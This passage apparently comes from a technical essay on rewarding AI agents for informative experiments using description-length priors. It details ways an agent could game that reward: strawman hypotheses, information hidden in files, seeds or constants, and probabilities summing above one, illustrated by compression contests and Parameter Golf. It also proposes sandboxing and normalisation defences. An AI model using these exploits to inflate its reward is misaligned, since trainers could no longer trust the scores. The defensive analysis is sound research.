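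The choice of encoding also causes problems in practice. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik report that writing quantifiers such as "some" and "most" as bit strings in different ways can change their order of complexity. Observing people doesn't readily settle the choice either. In simulated category-learning experiments, researchers could recover the learner's set of logical operators in well under one percent of cases.

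They propose replacing length with ease of learning. A neural network learns the meaning of "at least 4" faster than that of "at least 6 or at most 2", and two very different types of network learn quantifiers in largely the same order. Their conjecture is that sufficiently general learners share such an order for the meanings that human languages use. They note that the conjecture is false without some such restriction, because the no-free-lunch theorems allow different learners to have different orders for arbitrary meanings. Using ease of learning as a scoring rule for experiments would require training a network on the predictions of every hypothesis, and the evidence so far covers the meanings of words, not scientific theories.

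A trainer has to choose a language for reasons outside the mathematics, for example because people in the field already write their models in it. Any choice will make some strawmen shorter than their plausibility warrants, and an agent can search for them. But if the trainer fixes the language before the agent writes anything, and counts the length of every later definition, the agent can only use strawmen that are already short in that language.

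## Information left out of the count

Fixing the language and counting every definition protect the prior only if the text the trainer measures contains the whole hypothesis. When a hypothesis is submitted as a program, the computer that runs it also has file names, libraries, settings and perhaps an internet connection. The agent can shorten the measured text by putting part of the hypothesis in any of these places.

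The agent doesn't have to hide much information. In the running example, strawman C takes 26 bits. If the agent moves eight of them, the size of a single character, to a place nobody measures, C appears to take 18 bits, the same as the "no effect" strawman earlier. Testing C then earns nearly three times as much as testing the serious rival B.

Organisers of data-compression contests have dealt with this problem since the 1990s, because their entrants also win by making something look short.

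### How compression contests learned to count

Mahoney's *Better Archiver with Recursive Functionality (BARF)* presents a joke program that shortens any non-empty file by at least one byte, so repeated passes reduce any file to nothing. No real compressor can do this, because there are 2^n files of n bits but only 2^n − 1 shorter ones, counting the empty file. At least two files would need the same compressed version.

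BARF chooses among 257 methods. The first recognises the 14 files of the Calgary corpus, a standard test set, and replaces each with a one-byte number, since the decompressor stores their contents. This method compresses other files in an ordinary way. If that doesn't make a file shorter, BARF uses one of the other 256 methods, one for each possible first byte. The method deletes that byte and records its value in the file's extension. A file that began with byte 0 gets the extension .x0a, and one that began with byte 255 gets .x9v. The choice among 256 methods carries exactly eight bits, the same as the deleted byte.

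Mahoney used BARF to reduce a file of a million random digits from 415,241 bytes to 415,238 in three passes, but the file's name grew by twelve characters. The file comes from a challenge that Nelson (2009) described in *The Million Random Digit Challenge*. Nelson required the program and its data together to be smaller than the original file, and nobody had managed this in seven years.

Toohey (2025), in *Coding challenge goes wrong*, describes a dispute over a similar trick. In 2001 Mike Goldman offered $5,000 to anyone who could compress a file of random data, and agreed to accept several compressed files instead of one. Patrick Craig asked for a 3 MB file and split it into 219 pieces, removing the same character at each split. His decompressor joined the pieces, putting the character back between them. Goldman refused to pay. Jollans (2017), in *Compression of random binary data*, quotes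 the objection that the pieces plus the information in the file system are larger than the original. The arithmetic supports this, since the pieces average about 13,700 bytes and recording a length of that size takes about 14 bits, while removing a character saves only 8.

The contests' rules now cover most of these ways to hide information. Mahoney's *Rules for the Large Text Compression Benchmark* rank programs by the combined size of a compressed gigabyte of Wikipedia and a zip file containing the decompressor and everything it needs. The decompressor must work without a network connection, and renaming the compressed file must not change the output. The length of any settings the decompressor needs also counts. The programming language must be public, general-purpose and not designed to improve the ranking, which would exclude MetaGolfScript. Entrants may tune a program to this one file,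 even if it fails on every other, because the tuning is part of the decompressor, whose size is counted.

By this count, BARF ranks 214th of the 215 programs in Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*. It needs 759 million bytes, including about one million for the decompressor, while the leading program needs 107 million.

The Hutter Prize uses the same gigabyte of text. Its total includes the compression program, the archive that reproduces the text, and the length of any command-line options needed to compile or run them. The programs may use standard libraries for tasks such as reading files, but no outside information. The older Calgary challenge had a simpler rule, which Mahoney's continuation keeps, that a program may read only the other files in its own archive.

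In *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, Gwern explains that these rules work because an entrant who memorises the text only moves it from the compressed file into the program, and both count. But Gwern also argues that counting the program excludes modern AI. A model that is a terabyte larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits per byte of text must compress about 800 terabytes of text to make up for its extra size.

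A trainer who scores hypotheses can avoid this drawback. Any length that all the hypotheses share, including the interpreter's, cancels when they are compared. The trainer can therefore provide a large interpreter and extensive libraries without counting their length, provided the agent can't change them.

### Imports, stored results and settings

A fixed library works like a larger set of primitives. It favours some hypotheses over others, but the agent can't choose which ones. If the agent can add to the library, it can make a long hypothesis count as a short one. Coding agents usually have a folder for their work, so an agent could save the strawman there as c.py and submit the single line "from c import predict", which is 21 characters however long c.py is. Doing the same for every hypothesis on the list would make the weights equal again.

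A different problem arises if hypotheses can read the laboratory's own records. Suppose the favourite, A, gives each yes-or-no result a probability of 0.9 or 0.1 and is right nine times out of ten. Encoding the results under A then takes an average of 0.469 bits each. A rival that stores the results in its own text needs no bits for the second part of the two-part code, but it adds one bit per result to the first part, so it falls further behind A as the data accumulate. If the rival can instead open the results file, the extra text might take only 20 characters, or 160 bits, however many results there are. The rival then overtakes A after about 340 results. It contains no information about the next experiment, so the agent can refute it whenever it wants and collect a large realised gain.

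Network access is worse still, because the remote server can hold any amount of information and can change its answers after the trainer has measured the program. The program could also query a language model for predictions, and the measured length would then include the query but not the model.

Settings hold less information, but a few bits are enough. If a program uses random numbers, the agent can try 1,000 starting values (seeds) and keep the one that gives the predictions it wants. This choice can carry up to 10 bits, which don't appear in the program's text if the agent supplies the seed as a command-line option. The order of the list can also hold information. Twenty hypotheses can be arranged in 20! orders, so a program that has access to the whole list could extract up to 61 bits from the order.

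### Constants with too many digits

A constant can hold information that the count leaves out if the trainer counts it as one symbol regardless of how many digits it has. For example, the constant 0.37481290 and the rule "for experiment x, predict the xth pair of digits" give the predictions 37, 48, 12 and 90 for the first four experiments. The agent could add digits to cover any number of experiments without increasing the counted length.

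Piantadosi (2018), in *One parameter is always enough*, does this with an equation that looks like ordinary science. With data scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and numbered x = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the equation is

f(x) = sin²(2^(rx) · arcsin √θ)

where θ is the only adjustable constant and r sets the precision. The function sin² repeats every half-turn, so whole half-turns make no difference. Writing the angle as a binary fraction of a half-turn, each doubling moves the digits one place to the left and drops the first. The factor 2^(rx) therefore brings the digits for data point x to the front, and r of them fix f(x) to within about π/2^r. With r = 8 the error is at most about 0.012. In the example shown in Mother Jones' *How to draw an elephant using trigonometry* (2018), the points form an elephant.

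To fit 1,000 points at this precision, θ needs about 8,000 binary digits. This single number encodes all the data, at eight bits per point.

The number of constants is therefore a poor guide to how much a formula can fit. The sine wave sin(ax + b) has two constants, but it can't pass through heights 0, 0 and 1 at x = 0, 1 and 2. The first two heights force a to be a multiple of π, so the third height is also 0. Murphy's prior, which lowers a model's weight by the same factor for each free parameter, would still favour Piantadosi's equation over the sine wave. The model evidence would correct this, because only about one in 2^8000 of the possible values of θ fits all 1,000 points. But the scoring rule would have to average over all possible values of θ instead of accepting the one the agent chose.

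The usual charge for a constant in minimum description length is about half of log₂ n bits, where n is the number of observations used to fit it. A coin shows where this comes from. After 100 tosses, the estimate of its bias is uncertain by about 0.05 in either direction, so it makes sense to distinguish only about ten values between 0 and 1, spaced 0.1 apart. Choosing one of ten values takes 3.32 bits, which is half of log₂ 100. For a nearly fair coin, rounding to the nearest of these values adds at most about 0.7 bits to the length of the data. Another decimal digit would take 3.32 bits and save less than one. With 10,000 tosses the sensible spacing is 0.01, and the cost is 6.64 bits. (For other kinds of constant there is also a fixed amount, which depends on the range of plausible values and the noise.)

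The number of bits counted for each constant also affects hypotheses written in good faith. Computers normally store a constant in 64 bits, but 100 measurements support only 3.32 bits of precision. If the trainer counts all 64, each extra constant divides a hypothesis's weight by 2^64. If the trainer counts only 3.32, each one divides the weight by ten. The excess digits are padding, which a rewriter can remove by rounding.

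A flat penalty of half of log₂ n bits per constant would not protect against Piantadosi's equation. For 1,000 data points the penalty is about 5 bits, while the equation's constant θ holds 8,000 bits. The penalty is suitable only when small changes in a constant make small changes in the predictions, and in this equation changing a distant digit of θ can completely change the prediction for a later point. The trainer should therefore count the digits that the agent writes and run the program with only those digits. Half of log₂ n then indicates how many binary digits an ordinary hypothesis needs for each constant.

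### Probabilities that add up to more than one

A reported length can also be too small when no information is hidden, because it isn't the length of any code. The main recent evidence comes from Parameter Golf, a contest that OpenAI held from 18 March to 30 April 2026. Entrants had ten minutes on eight H100 processors to train a language model. The model and its code had to fit in 16 MB, and the winner was the model that best predicted a collection of web pages. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants, the vast majority of whom mentioned using coding agents.

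The score was in bits per byte:

bits per byte = Σ log₂(1 / p(token)) / number of bytes in the text

where p(token) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Parameter Golf*, describe this as the length of the text under an arithmetic code. An arithmetic coder divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible token, each as long as the token's probability. It picks the segment of the actual token, divides that in the same way for the next token, and continues to the end of the text. The shorter the final segment, the more bits it takes to specify a point inside it. If the probabilities add up to more than one, the segments don't fit on the line without overlapping, and a decoder can't tell which token a point stands for. (The Kraft inequality expresses the same limit for whole codewords.)

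The organisers' counting rules resembled those of the older contests, except that the 16 MB was a limit and not part of the score. According to Mintlify's *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, the limit covered the code and the compressed model, and a program could use training data during evaluation only if the data fitted within the limit. The rules also banned network access. Entrants could import outside Python libraries without counting them toward the limit, "within reason", as CodeSOTA puts it. A program could follow all of these rules and still produce invalid probabilities.

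OpenAI's starter model scored 1.2244 bits per byte, and the best valid entry reached about 1.06. Some entrants reported far lower scores. RoyiRa, in *Record*, reported 0.0887 from only 622 KB. At that rate, a gigabyte of text would shrink to 11 MB.

Entries of this kind used an n-gram cache, a running table of which tokens have followed each recent sequence of tokens (the context). To save memory, a program can use a hash function to assign each combination of context and next token to one of a fixed number of buckets, and store only a count for each bucket. The program estimates a token's probability by dividing the count in its bucket by the count for the context. If two combinations share a bucket, the count used for each includes the other's occurrences.

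The error is easiest to see with one bucket for the combinations and one for the contexts. After 500 tokens, both counts are 500. The program looks up the token that actually came next, gets a probability of 500/500 = 1, and reports a code length of zero bits. Any of the 1,024 tokens in the starter model's vocabulary would have gotten the same probability, so the probabilities add up to 1,024. Dividing by that total gives each token a probability of 1/1,024, which takes 10 bits, the same as a blind guess. At about 2.4 bytes per token, the true score is 4.2 bits per byte instead of zero.

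Tables with more buckets have fewer collisions, but the effect can still be large. Idan3011's *Normalized N-gram + Bayesian First-Match (val_bpb 0.3922)*, submitted as pull request 972 to the contest's shared code, reported 0.3922 bits per byte. AnirudhRahul's *Rerun of #972 with actual full-vocab normalization* divided by the sum over the whole vocabulary and got 1.5134, which is worse than the starter model. The difference is about 2.7 bits per token, so if nothing else changed between the two runs, the original probabilities added up to between six and seven on average. The first entry's title suggests that its author made an honest mistake and believed the probabilities were normalised.

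If a real compressor leaves out information needed to recover the file, the error shows up when someone decompresses it. *StateSMix* (2026) describes a compressor whose hash tables have about 16 million slots. Each slot stores a 64-bit key identifying its context, so the program can reject an entry that belongs to a different context.

*Parameter Golf*, by the blogger leon2k2k2k, explains a second way entrants ended up with too much probability. They wanted to combine a neural network that predicts tokens with PPM-D, an older method that predicts single bytes. To turn a token's probability p into probabilities for its n bytes, they gave each byte p^(1/n).

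For example, suppose four two-byte tokens each have a probability of 1/4 and a different first byte. The correct probabilities are 1/4 for the first byte and 1 for the second, since the first byte determines the second. The entrants' formula gives 1/2 for each. The product is 1/4 either way, so the error has no effect until the predictor is mixed with another. Suppose a second predictor has the same information and correctly gives 1/4 and 1. Averaging the two gives 3/8 for the first byte and 3/4 for the second, a product of 0.281 for each token. The four tokens' probabilities then add up to 1.125. Each token now seems to take 1.83 bits instead of 2, although the second predictor has added no information. According to leon2k2k2k, PPM-D brought no improvement over the network alone when the conversion was done correctly.

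Two other errors made scores look better than they were. One program checked whether the next token continued a word before deciding whether to adjust its prediction, so the prediction depended on the token it was meant to predict. Another entry converted the text to lower case first, so it never had to predict the capitals, and nobody could have recovered them from its output. The organisers ruled this out but accepted a later method that marked capitals with special tokens, because it preserved the whole text.

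The contest had started without a complete set of rules. During it, the participants agreed on four conditions for a valid score:

- The prediction for a token may depend only on earlier tokens.
- The probabilities of all possible tokens must add up to one.
- A model may learn from a passage of the test text only after that passage has received its score.
- Each token gets exactly one score.

### How the errors spread

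OpenAI found that when a rule-breaking entry scored unusually well, other participants' agents sometimes copied the idea and built on it. An agent told to improve a score tends to start from the best-scoring entry it can find, and the best-scoring entries were often invalid.

People also passed on errors, often without knowing it. On the day before the contest closed, several entries beat the record of 1.0576 by surprisingly large margins, with scores as low as 1.043, because a shared data-preparation script had let the models train on 80% of the test set. The test set consisted of documents 0 to 49,999, but by default the script started the training data at document 10,000. Most of the entrants had inherited the script from earlier submissions. The 1.043 entry came from the person who had first found and fixed the bug, which had since returned by accident.

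Such errors can also affect research on the results. Paudel and Sheshappanavar analysed 1,430 scores after excluding 48 below 0.9 bits per byte, which they suspected of training on the test data. Among the 429 entries that scored below 1.10, they found that one form of n-gram prediction was associated with an improvement of 0.080, far more than any other technique. But leon2k2k2k places the invalid PPM-D scores between 0.8 and 1.0, so a cutoff at 0.9 would leave some of them in the data. Part of the apparent benefit may therefore come from probabilities that add up to more than one. The final record does include a valid n-gram component, so the technique probably helps a little.

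Parameter Golf is not evidence that agents set out to cheat on description length, because it measured how well models compress web pages, not how plausible scientific hypotheses are, and many of the errors were inadvertent. But reinforcement learning rewards inadvertent errors as readily as deliberate cheating.

### Checking a hypothesis before paying for it

The same errors could easily occur in a reward for experiments. A hypothesis could assign a probability of 0.9 to both "yes" and "no". After ten results, Bayes' rule would favour it by 1.8^10, or about 357 to one, over a valid hypothesis that gives each answer 0.5, although neither predicts anything.

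If every hypothesis on the list inflates its probabilities by the same factor, the credences don't change, because the factor cancels in Bayes' rule. But the expected gain multiplies the gain from each result by p(y | x), which is inflated by that factor. If the factor is 1,000, Experiment 2 in the running example would earn 717 bits instead of 0.717. The limit for a yes-or-no experiment is one bit, so a trainer could at least catch this case by checking the reward.

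A safer design makes invalid probabilities impossible. For a yes-or-no experiment, the hypothesis should return one number between 0 and 1, the probability of "yes", and the trainer should subtract it from 1 to get the probability of "no". An experiment with 1,024 possible results can work the same way if ten yes-or-no questions identify each result. The hypothesis gives the probability of "yes" at each question, given the answers so far, and the trainer multiplies the probabilities of the answers that lead to each result, so the 1,024 products always add up to 1.

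For numerical measurements, a probability density can correctly exceed one, for example when a hypothesis predicts a length to within a tenth of a metre, but the total area under the density must be one. The trainer can divide the scale into fixed intervals and ask for the probability that the result lies below each boundary, which must rise from 0 to 1. The intervals must be the same for every hypothesis. Otherwise, the agent could give a strawman an advantage by having it predict only whether a quantity rises or falls while its rivals predict the exact value. Dropping the capitals gave the lower-case entry the same kind of advantage.

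To catch hidden information, the trainer should measure the length of the submitted text directly and then run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment. Each hypothesis should be one self-contained program, copied to a fresh sandbox under a standard name. The program should have no network connection, no access to the agent's folder, earlier results or other hypotheses, and no settings that the agent can choose. It should use only library copies that the trainer froze before the agent started, and the trainer should supply any random seed. A program that needs a particular constant, table or seed can still include it in its own text, where it adds to the measured length.

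The trainer can test whether the count includes the whole hypothesis by encoding the hypothesis as bits, moving only those bits to a clean machine, and rebuilding the program there. If the rebuilt program makes different predictions, some of the hypothesis was outside those bits. If the decoder can't rebuild the program, the reported length was not the length of a working code. As when checking a rewriter's work, the trainer should compare predictions for the experiment the agent has proposed, among others.

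The checks also have to come before the reward. Maio recalls in *Return to the Competition* that the organisers of Parameter Golf banned n-gram caching retroactively on 27 March, nine days into the contest, which put a newly submitted score of 0.9642 at risk of disqualification. On some days OpenAI received hundreds of entries, so it later used an automated reviewer to flag suspicious ones for people to inspect. Organisers can correct a leaderboard afterwards, but a reward has already changed the agent's parameters by the time anyone finds the error. The trainer would have to go back to an earlier copy of the agent and repeat the training.

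## Fixed programming, formula and rule languages

After these checks, a trainer knows that the measured text contains the whole hypothesis, but still has to choose the language the agent writes it in. The languages differ mainly in how many concepts they provide. Some provide almost none, so most scientific ideas need very long descriptions. Others base the length assigned to each symbol on published equations, which gives familiar ideas shorter descriptions than unfamiliar ones.

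### A universal language with a 232-bit interpreter

Lambda calculus, which Alonzo Church devised in the 1930s, can express any computation using only functions. In John Tromp's binary lambda calculus, expressions are written in 0s and 1s. A function begins with 00, and the application of one expression to another begins with 01. A variable is a run of 1s followed by a 0, and the number of 1s shows which enclosing function it belongs to. The function that returns its input unchanged is 0010. A reader can always tell where an expression ends, so the expressions form a prefix code.

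They also use up the Kraft inequality's allowance exactly. Let S be the sum of 2^-length over all expressions. The variables contribute 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1/2. A function consists of two digits and another expression, and an application consists of two digits and two expressions, so

S = 1/2 + S/4 + S²/4

The solutions are 1 and 2, and the Kraft inequality excludes 2.

Tromp's interpreter for the language, written in the language itself, takes 232 bits. A language this small leaves its designer little room to favour a particular hypothesis and has no libraries for the agent to exploit. But by the invariance theorem, switching to another language with an equally small interpreter could change a hypothesis's length by a couple of hundred bits, while the hypotheses themselves are only 20 to 26 bits long.

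A small language can also introduce biases that nobody intended and no scientist would defend. This language has no built-in numbers, so programmers usually represent the number n as a function that applies another function n times. With this convention, the textbook definition of exponentiation takes 11 bits, multiplication 19 and addition 33. If two hypotheses differ only in whether they raise one count to the power of another or add the two, the one with the power is 22 bits shorter, so the prior favours it by about four million to one.

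The agent can still write short strawmen, such as "always predict no" in 8 bits and "always predict yes" in 9. One 18-bit expression runs forever, so the trainer also needs a time limit. In principle the language can express anything a computer can calculate, but the agent would have to construct decimals before it could write a hypothesis about temperatures, and few people could check the result by reading it.

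### Python with and without imports

Python is much easier to read, and language models write it well. The trainer can measure a program's length in characters at eight bits each, in tokens, or in nodes of the syntax tree, the structure Python builds when it reads a program. Counting nodes is probably best because comments, spacing and long variable names then add nothing to the length, though redundant code still adds to it.

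The rules on imports can matter more than the unit. Suppose one hypothesis is that a dye diffuses from a sharp boundary, so its concentration follows the error function, erf. If the agent may use Python's math module, "from math import erf" takes 20 characters. Without it, a compact power-series definition takes 92, which is 576 bits more at 8 bits per character. A rival hypothesis of exponential decay needs no import, because Python has an operator for powers. Banning imports therefore puts diffusion 576 bits further behind exponential decay, regardless of how the dye behaves.

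Allowing a frozen set of libraries avoids this, and if the trainer loads them automatically, no hypothesis needs the import line. But the agent can then also use any function in them to build strawmen while adding little description length, and a large scientific library has thousands of functions. A reasonable compromise is to allow the functions that people in the field use regularly and make the agent define the rest. Sandboxing keeps the agent from adding its own modules.

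*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* offers some support for measuring length in Python, because it reports a link between short programs and accurate predictions. A language model wrote up to 30 programs that might be controlling an agent and combined their predictions using Bayes' rule. The paper compared runs with different numbers of candidate programs, for scripted agents, people, and AI agents doing simulated housework.

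Although the likelihood ignored program length, length still affected the results. The prompt asked for concise code, and each program's prior was the product of the probabilities that the language model gave to its tokens, so extra tokens usually lowered the prior. The comparison was also between averages over whole sets of programs. It is therefore weak evidence that a shorter program is more likely to be right than a longer one that fits equally well.

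One of the published sample programs contains a method that loops through the furniture and objects in a room, does nothing with them, and is never used. The model probably copied it from a template in the prompt. The template's length cancels if every hypothesis includes it, but if only the serious hypotheses do, the extra length lowers their prior relative to the others.

The same paper tested a narrower language by making the model describe each agent as an explicit set of states with rules for moving between them. In the housework simulation, this cut accuracy from 54% to 44% with one language model and raised it from 44% to 51% with another, though the second comparison has wide error margins. Whether a restriction helps may depend on which model writes the programs.

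### A rule language small enough to search

A trainer can go further and use a language that covers only one subject. *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) describes a computer version of Zendo, the rule-finding game with coloured pieces. Its grammar has five kinds of rule, 14 properties such as "red" and "flat", and three relations such as "touching". The evaluation software gives equal probability to the alternatives at each choice, so a rule's length is the sum of the logarithms of the numbers of alternatives. Reading the published grammar literally, with whole numbers from one to seven, gives these lengths:

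| Rule | Alternatives at each choice | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| An odd number of pieces | 5 × 5 | 4.64 |
| No pyramids | 5 × 6 × 14 | 8.71 |
| At least 3 blue pieces | 5 × 6 × 7 × 14 | 11.52 |
| More red pieces than blue pieces | 5 × 7 × 14 × 14 | 12.74 |
| At least 3 red pieces and exactly 1 pyramid | 5 × 2 × 2,940 × 2,940 | 26.37 |

Rules in such a language can't be vague, because each one gives a definite answer for every arrangement. By the same reading, the language has only 13,437 rules without "and" or "or", counting different wordings of the same rule separately. A computer can search all of these for the shortest wording of each rule, which is impossible in general for Python programs.

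ZendoWorld's rule language is small enough for the evaluation software to list the rival rules itself. To score an experiment, the software finds the 20 most probable rules that fit every arrangement labelled so far and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. It then uses these probabilities to compute the experiment's expected information gain.

Agents rewarded with this score couldn't gain anything by writing a strawman, because they wouldn't write the list of hypotheses. Earlier results also rule out any hypothesis they contradict, however short it is. The weights can still be lopsided. If only "an odd number of pieces" and "at least 3 blue pieces" remain, the shorter rule has 118 times the weight of the longer one, and an experiment that distinguishes them is worth just 0.07 bits.

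This scoring method revealed a weakness in agents that judge experiments by their own hypotheses. One agent kept a list of rules in English, considered ten arrangements at a time, and built the one with the highest expected gain according to its own list. Measured against the grammar's list, its experiments were less informative than random arrangements, and after about ten examples they provided almost no information. This happened even though the agent was not rewarded for writing bad hypotheses. The agent with the best score had an advantage because it searched the same grammar as the evaluators, but the random arrangements did not have that advantage.

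The drawback of a fixed grammar is that it may lack a predicate the agent needs. The agent that searched this grammar won 95.5% of its games but failed all five attempts at "the same number of blue pieces and red pieces", a rule that seven out of ten people found. It failed because the designers had deliberately removed the predicate for equal numbers from its language.

This rule can be expressed without the missing predicate, although *Playing ZendoWorld* describes that as impossible. An arrangement has at most seven pieces, so the rule can be written as "exactly 1 blue and exactly 1 red, or exactly 2 blue and exactly 2 red, or exactly 3 blue and exactly 3 red". This version takes 85.7 bits, compared with 12.74 for the version with the predicate. A search that starts with the shortest rules would never reach the longer version, and a length prior would give it almost no probability.

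Another agent in the study built its own vocabulary by having a model list the objects, properties and relations in the pictures. It also had a more general language for comparing quantities. It found the equal-numbers rule in two of three attempts when given written descriptions instead of pictures, but with pictures it won only 18.2% of its games overall. If a rewarded agent extended the language like this, the trainer would have to count each new term's definition in the description length.

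### Formulas with equal symbol prices

Many scientific hypotheses are equations. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, reviews a method that goes through every formula up to a certain size and picks the one with the shortest two-part code. Each operator, variable or constant counts as a node. A formula with k nodes and n different symbols needs

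k · log₂ n bits

for its structure. If the language includes the tangent function, tan(x) has two nodes and takes 2 bits. Otherwise one has to write sin(x)/cos(x), which has five nodes and four different symbols and takes 10.

These lengths don't quite fit a prefix code. The formula "x" has one node and one symbol, so its structure takes zero bits, which alone brings the Kraft sum to its limit of 1. The rule omits the bits needed to specify which symbols a formula uses, so it assigns too short a length to formulas that repeat a few symbols. This may do little harm when an astronomer compares equations, but an agent could exploit it. The trainer should set n to the number of symbols in the whole language.

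Desmond's treatment of constants is harder to exploit. It records each constant only as precisely as the data justify, using the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the fit worsens when the constant changes. Piantadosi's elephant equation encodes 1,000 data points in one constant, and the tiniest change to that constant ruins the fit, so the method would correctly assign the constant about 8,000 bits.

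A program can also search small formulas exhaustively, taking about 200 hours of processor time to cover all those with up to ten nodes. In a test on 100,000 noiseless points from a bell curve, the search identified the curve and wrote it with seven nodes. Only one of five other programs identified it, and that program used eleven nodes. For formulas of this size, a trainer could look up the shortest wording instead of relying on a rewriter. However, the search currently handles only one input variable, and formulas of any size describe a procedure or a mechanism with many steps poorly.

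Desmond's main example also shows how a serious-looking method can produce a natural strawman. Cosmologists describe the expansion rate of the universe, H, in terms of x = 1 + z, where z is the amount by which expansion has stretched the light from a distant object. The standard law, the Friedmann equation, has the form

H² = θ₀ + θ₁x³

where θ₀ and θ₁ are constants. On data from 1,590 supernovae, 36 formulas scored better than this. The best was H² = θ₀x^x, which was 7.1 bits shorter overall, or 136 times as probable.

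Desmond doesn't conclude that the Friedmann equation is wrong. The two formulas are nearly the same at small z, as their series show if matter makes up a third of the universe's energy and one leaves out the common scale:

x^x = 1 + z + z² + z³/2 + …

2/3 + x³/3 = 1 + z + z² + z³/3

Observations of more distant supernovae could distinguish the two formulas. An agent could list only these two and propose making those observations. If x^x fails, as cosmologists would expect, the agent earns a realised gain of 7.1 bits for refuting a law that hardly anyone would have believed. As a strawman, x^x is short and fits the existing data, so neither its length nor those data count against it.

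### Prices fitted to published equations

x^x is implausible because such expressions rarely occur in successful science. A language can reflect this by giving shorter codes to common symbols or to common combinations of symbols.

The search through supernova formulas used eight symbols: a variable, a constant, inversion, and the operators +, −, ×, ÷ and "to the power of". If all eight have codes of equal length, each takes 3 bits. Suppose instead that code lengths depend on how often each symbol appears in published equations. As an invented example, let a quarter of the symbols be variables, a quarter constants, an eighth each +, × and ÷, and a sixteenth powers. Variables and constants then take 2 bits each; +, × and ÷ take 3; and powers take 4.

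Suppose a symbol's code length also depends on its position. For example, the base of a power might be a variable half the time, while the exponent is a constant seven times in eight and a variable only once in 64.

| Formula | Equal prices, in bits | Fitted to symbols, in bits | Fitted to symbols and positions, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ₀x^x | 15 | 13 | 16 |
| θ₀ + θ₁x³ | 21 | 18 | 15.2 |

Fitting the code lengths of single symbols barely helps the Friedmann equation against x^x, because x^x consists of ordinary symbols. The Friedmann equation ranks ahead only when a symbol's code length depends on its position.

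The Bayesian machine scientist, a program that Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and others introduced in 2020, fits its prices to single symbols. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, give its prior for a formula m as

p(m) = exp[−Σ (αₒnₒ + βₒnₒ²)], summing over operators o

where nₒ is the number of times operator o appears. The fitted numbers α and β reproduce how often each operator occurs in a collection of formulas and how much this varies. The squared term lets the price change with repetition. If α were 1 and β were 0.5, for example, the first sine in a formula would add 1.5 to the exponent and the second would add 2.5.

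According to *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System* (2023), the original collection contained 4,080 expressions from Wikipedia's pages on equations named after people. The paper also introduces its own separate prior for adsorption, the way molecules stick to surfaces.

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo compared the machine scientist with PySR, a popular program for finding equations, on data that were just the constant 31 plus noise. Across twelve combinations of noise level and number of measurements, the machine scientist found the constant every time, while PySR with its default settings always chose something more complicated. PySR looks for a bend in the curve that relates accuracy to complexity, and the simplest formula is at the end of the curve, where there can be no bend. So a program with a sensible prior does find "no effect" when that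 is true. But the test didn't include a version of the machine scientist that penalises all operations equally, so it can't show what fitting the penalties contributed.

Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2023), in *Priors For Symbolic Regression*, fitted a prior to the combinations of symbols in a collection of 161 equations, 120 from physics textbooks, including Feynman's lectures, and 41 from Wikipedia. They point out that sin(sin(x₀ + x₁)) and sin(x₀) + sin(x₁) contain the same symbols, although a physicist would expect to see the second far more often. Their prior makes each symbol's probability depend on the operator directly above it in the formula's tree. If a combination never occurs in the collection, the prior uses how common the symbol is by itself, so no formula has zero probability.

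On the supernova data, the fitted prior removed x^x from the top four and moved the Friedmann equation up to fourth place, although the collection didn't contain it. The equation's gap to the leading formula fell from 7.1 bits to 2.5. An agent that listed only x^x and the Friedmann equation would now earn less than one bit for refuting x^x, instead of 7.1.

The benchmark results were less favourable to the fitted prior. Bartlett and colleagues generated noisy data from five standard test formulas and checked which selection methods recovered them. The method that gives every symbol the same code length usually did best. It always recovered √x, which often came third under the fitted prior because the collection used for fitting contains more general powers than square roots. The fitted prior needed about 10,000 data points to recover a straight line. It did best on only one formula, a curve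 that rises quickly and levels off, which looks much more like a physics textbook formula than the others.

### Primitives inferred from human learners

Another way to fit a language is to observe which rules people learn easily. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman did this in *The Logical Primitives of Thought* (2016). Participants saw sets of objects that differed in shape, colour and size, and learned from feedback which objects an invented word applied to. The study tested more than a hundred rules, some using only connectives such as "and" and "or", and others using quantifiers such as "every" and "there exists". It used a Bayesian learner that favoured short rules to predict, for each candidate set of primitives, how quickly people would learn each rule and what mistakes they would make.

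A language with a rich set of connectives and quantifiers over objects, but not over sets of objects, best matched people's learning. Minimal languages, such as one that builds everything from "not both", matched it less well. This counts against using a minimal language to represent what people find simple.

The experiment measures what people find easy to learn, which may not be what is true. This is a minor objection when controlling strawmen, because the aim is to give little credence to hypotheses that nobody would believe. The larger problem is that rules about coloured shapes are very different from theories in chemistry or cosmology, and nobody has fitted a language for scientific theories in this way.

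### Old ideas and new ones

Fitting a language to published equations favours ideas that resemble old ones. What happened to √x in the benchmarks is a mild example. A new law might use a combination that does not appear in the collection, and it would then start with less credence than a conventional but wrong law.

The main reply is that the code lengths don't depend on the agent. The physicists who wrote the 161 equations weren't trying to make anyone's strawman short, and the agent can't change the code lengths afterwards. A trainer can therefore accept some bias towards old ideas in return for protection against manipulation, as long as evidence can overcome it. In the invented example, a variable in the exponent takes 5.8 bits more than a constant. Two noisy measurements like those in the earlier "no effect" example, each providing 3.17 bits of evidence, would outweigh that difference.

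The reward also affects how much the bias discourages new ideas. If the agent is rewarded for expected gain, testing an unconventional hypothesis earns little, because the scoring rule assigns the hypothesis a low probability. If it is rewarded for realised gain, an agent with good reason to believe the hypothesis can earn a large reward by confirming it.

The reply is convincing about tampering with description lengths, but an agent can still search a fixed language for hypotheses with undeservedly short descriptions. A fitted language gives short descriptions to conventional strawmen, such as an inverse-square law for something that obviously doesn't weaken with distance. The choice of collection also matters. Bartlett and colleagues found that their prior made a formula about 1.5 times as probable when it divided by an adjustable constant as when it multiplied by such a constant, although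 both versions make the same predictions. They note that another collection could reverse this. Merging hypotheses with the same predictions would solve that problem. As with a learned library, the trainer should also leave anything the agent has written out of the collection.

### Scoring under several languages

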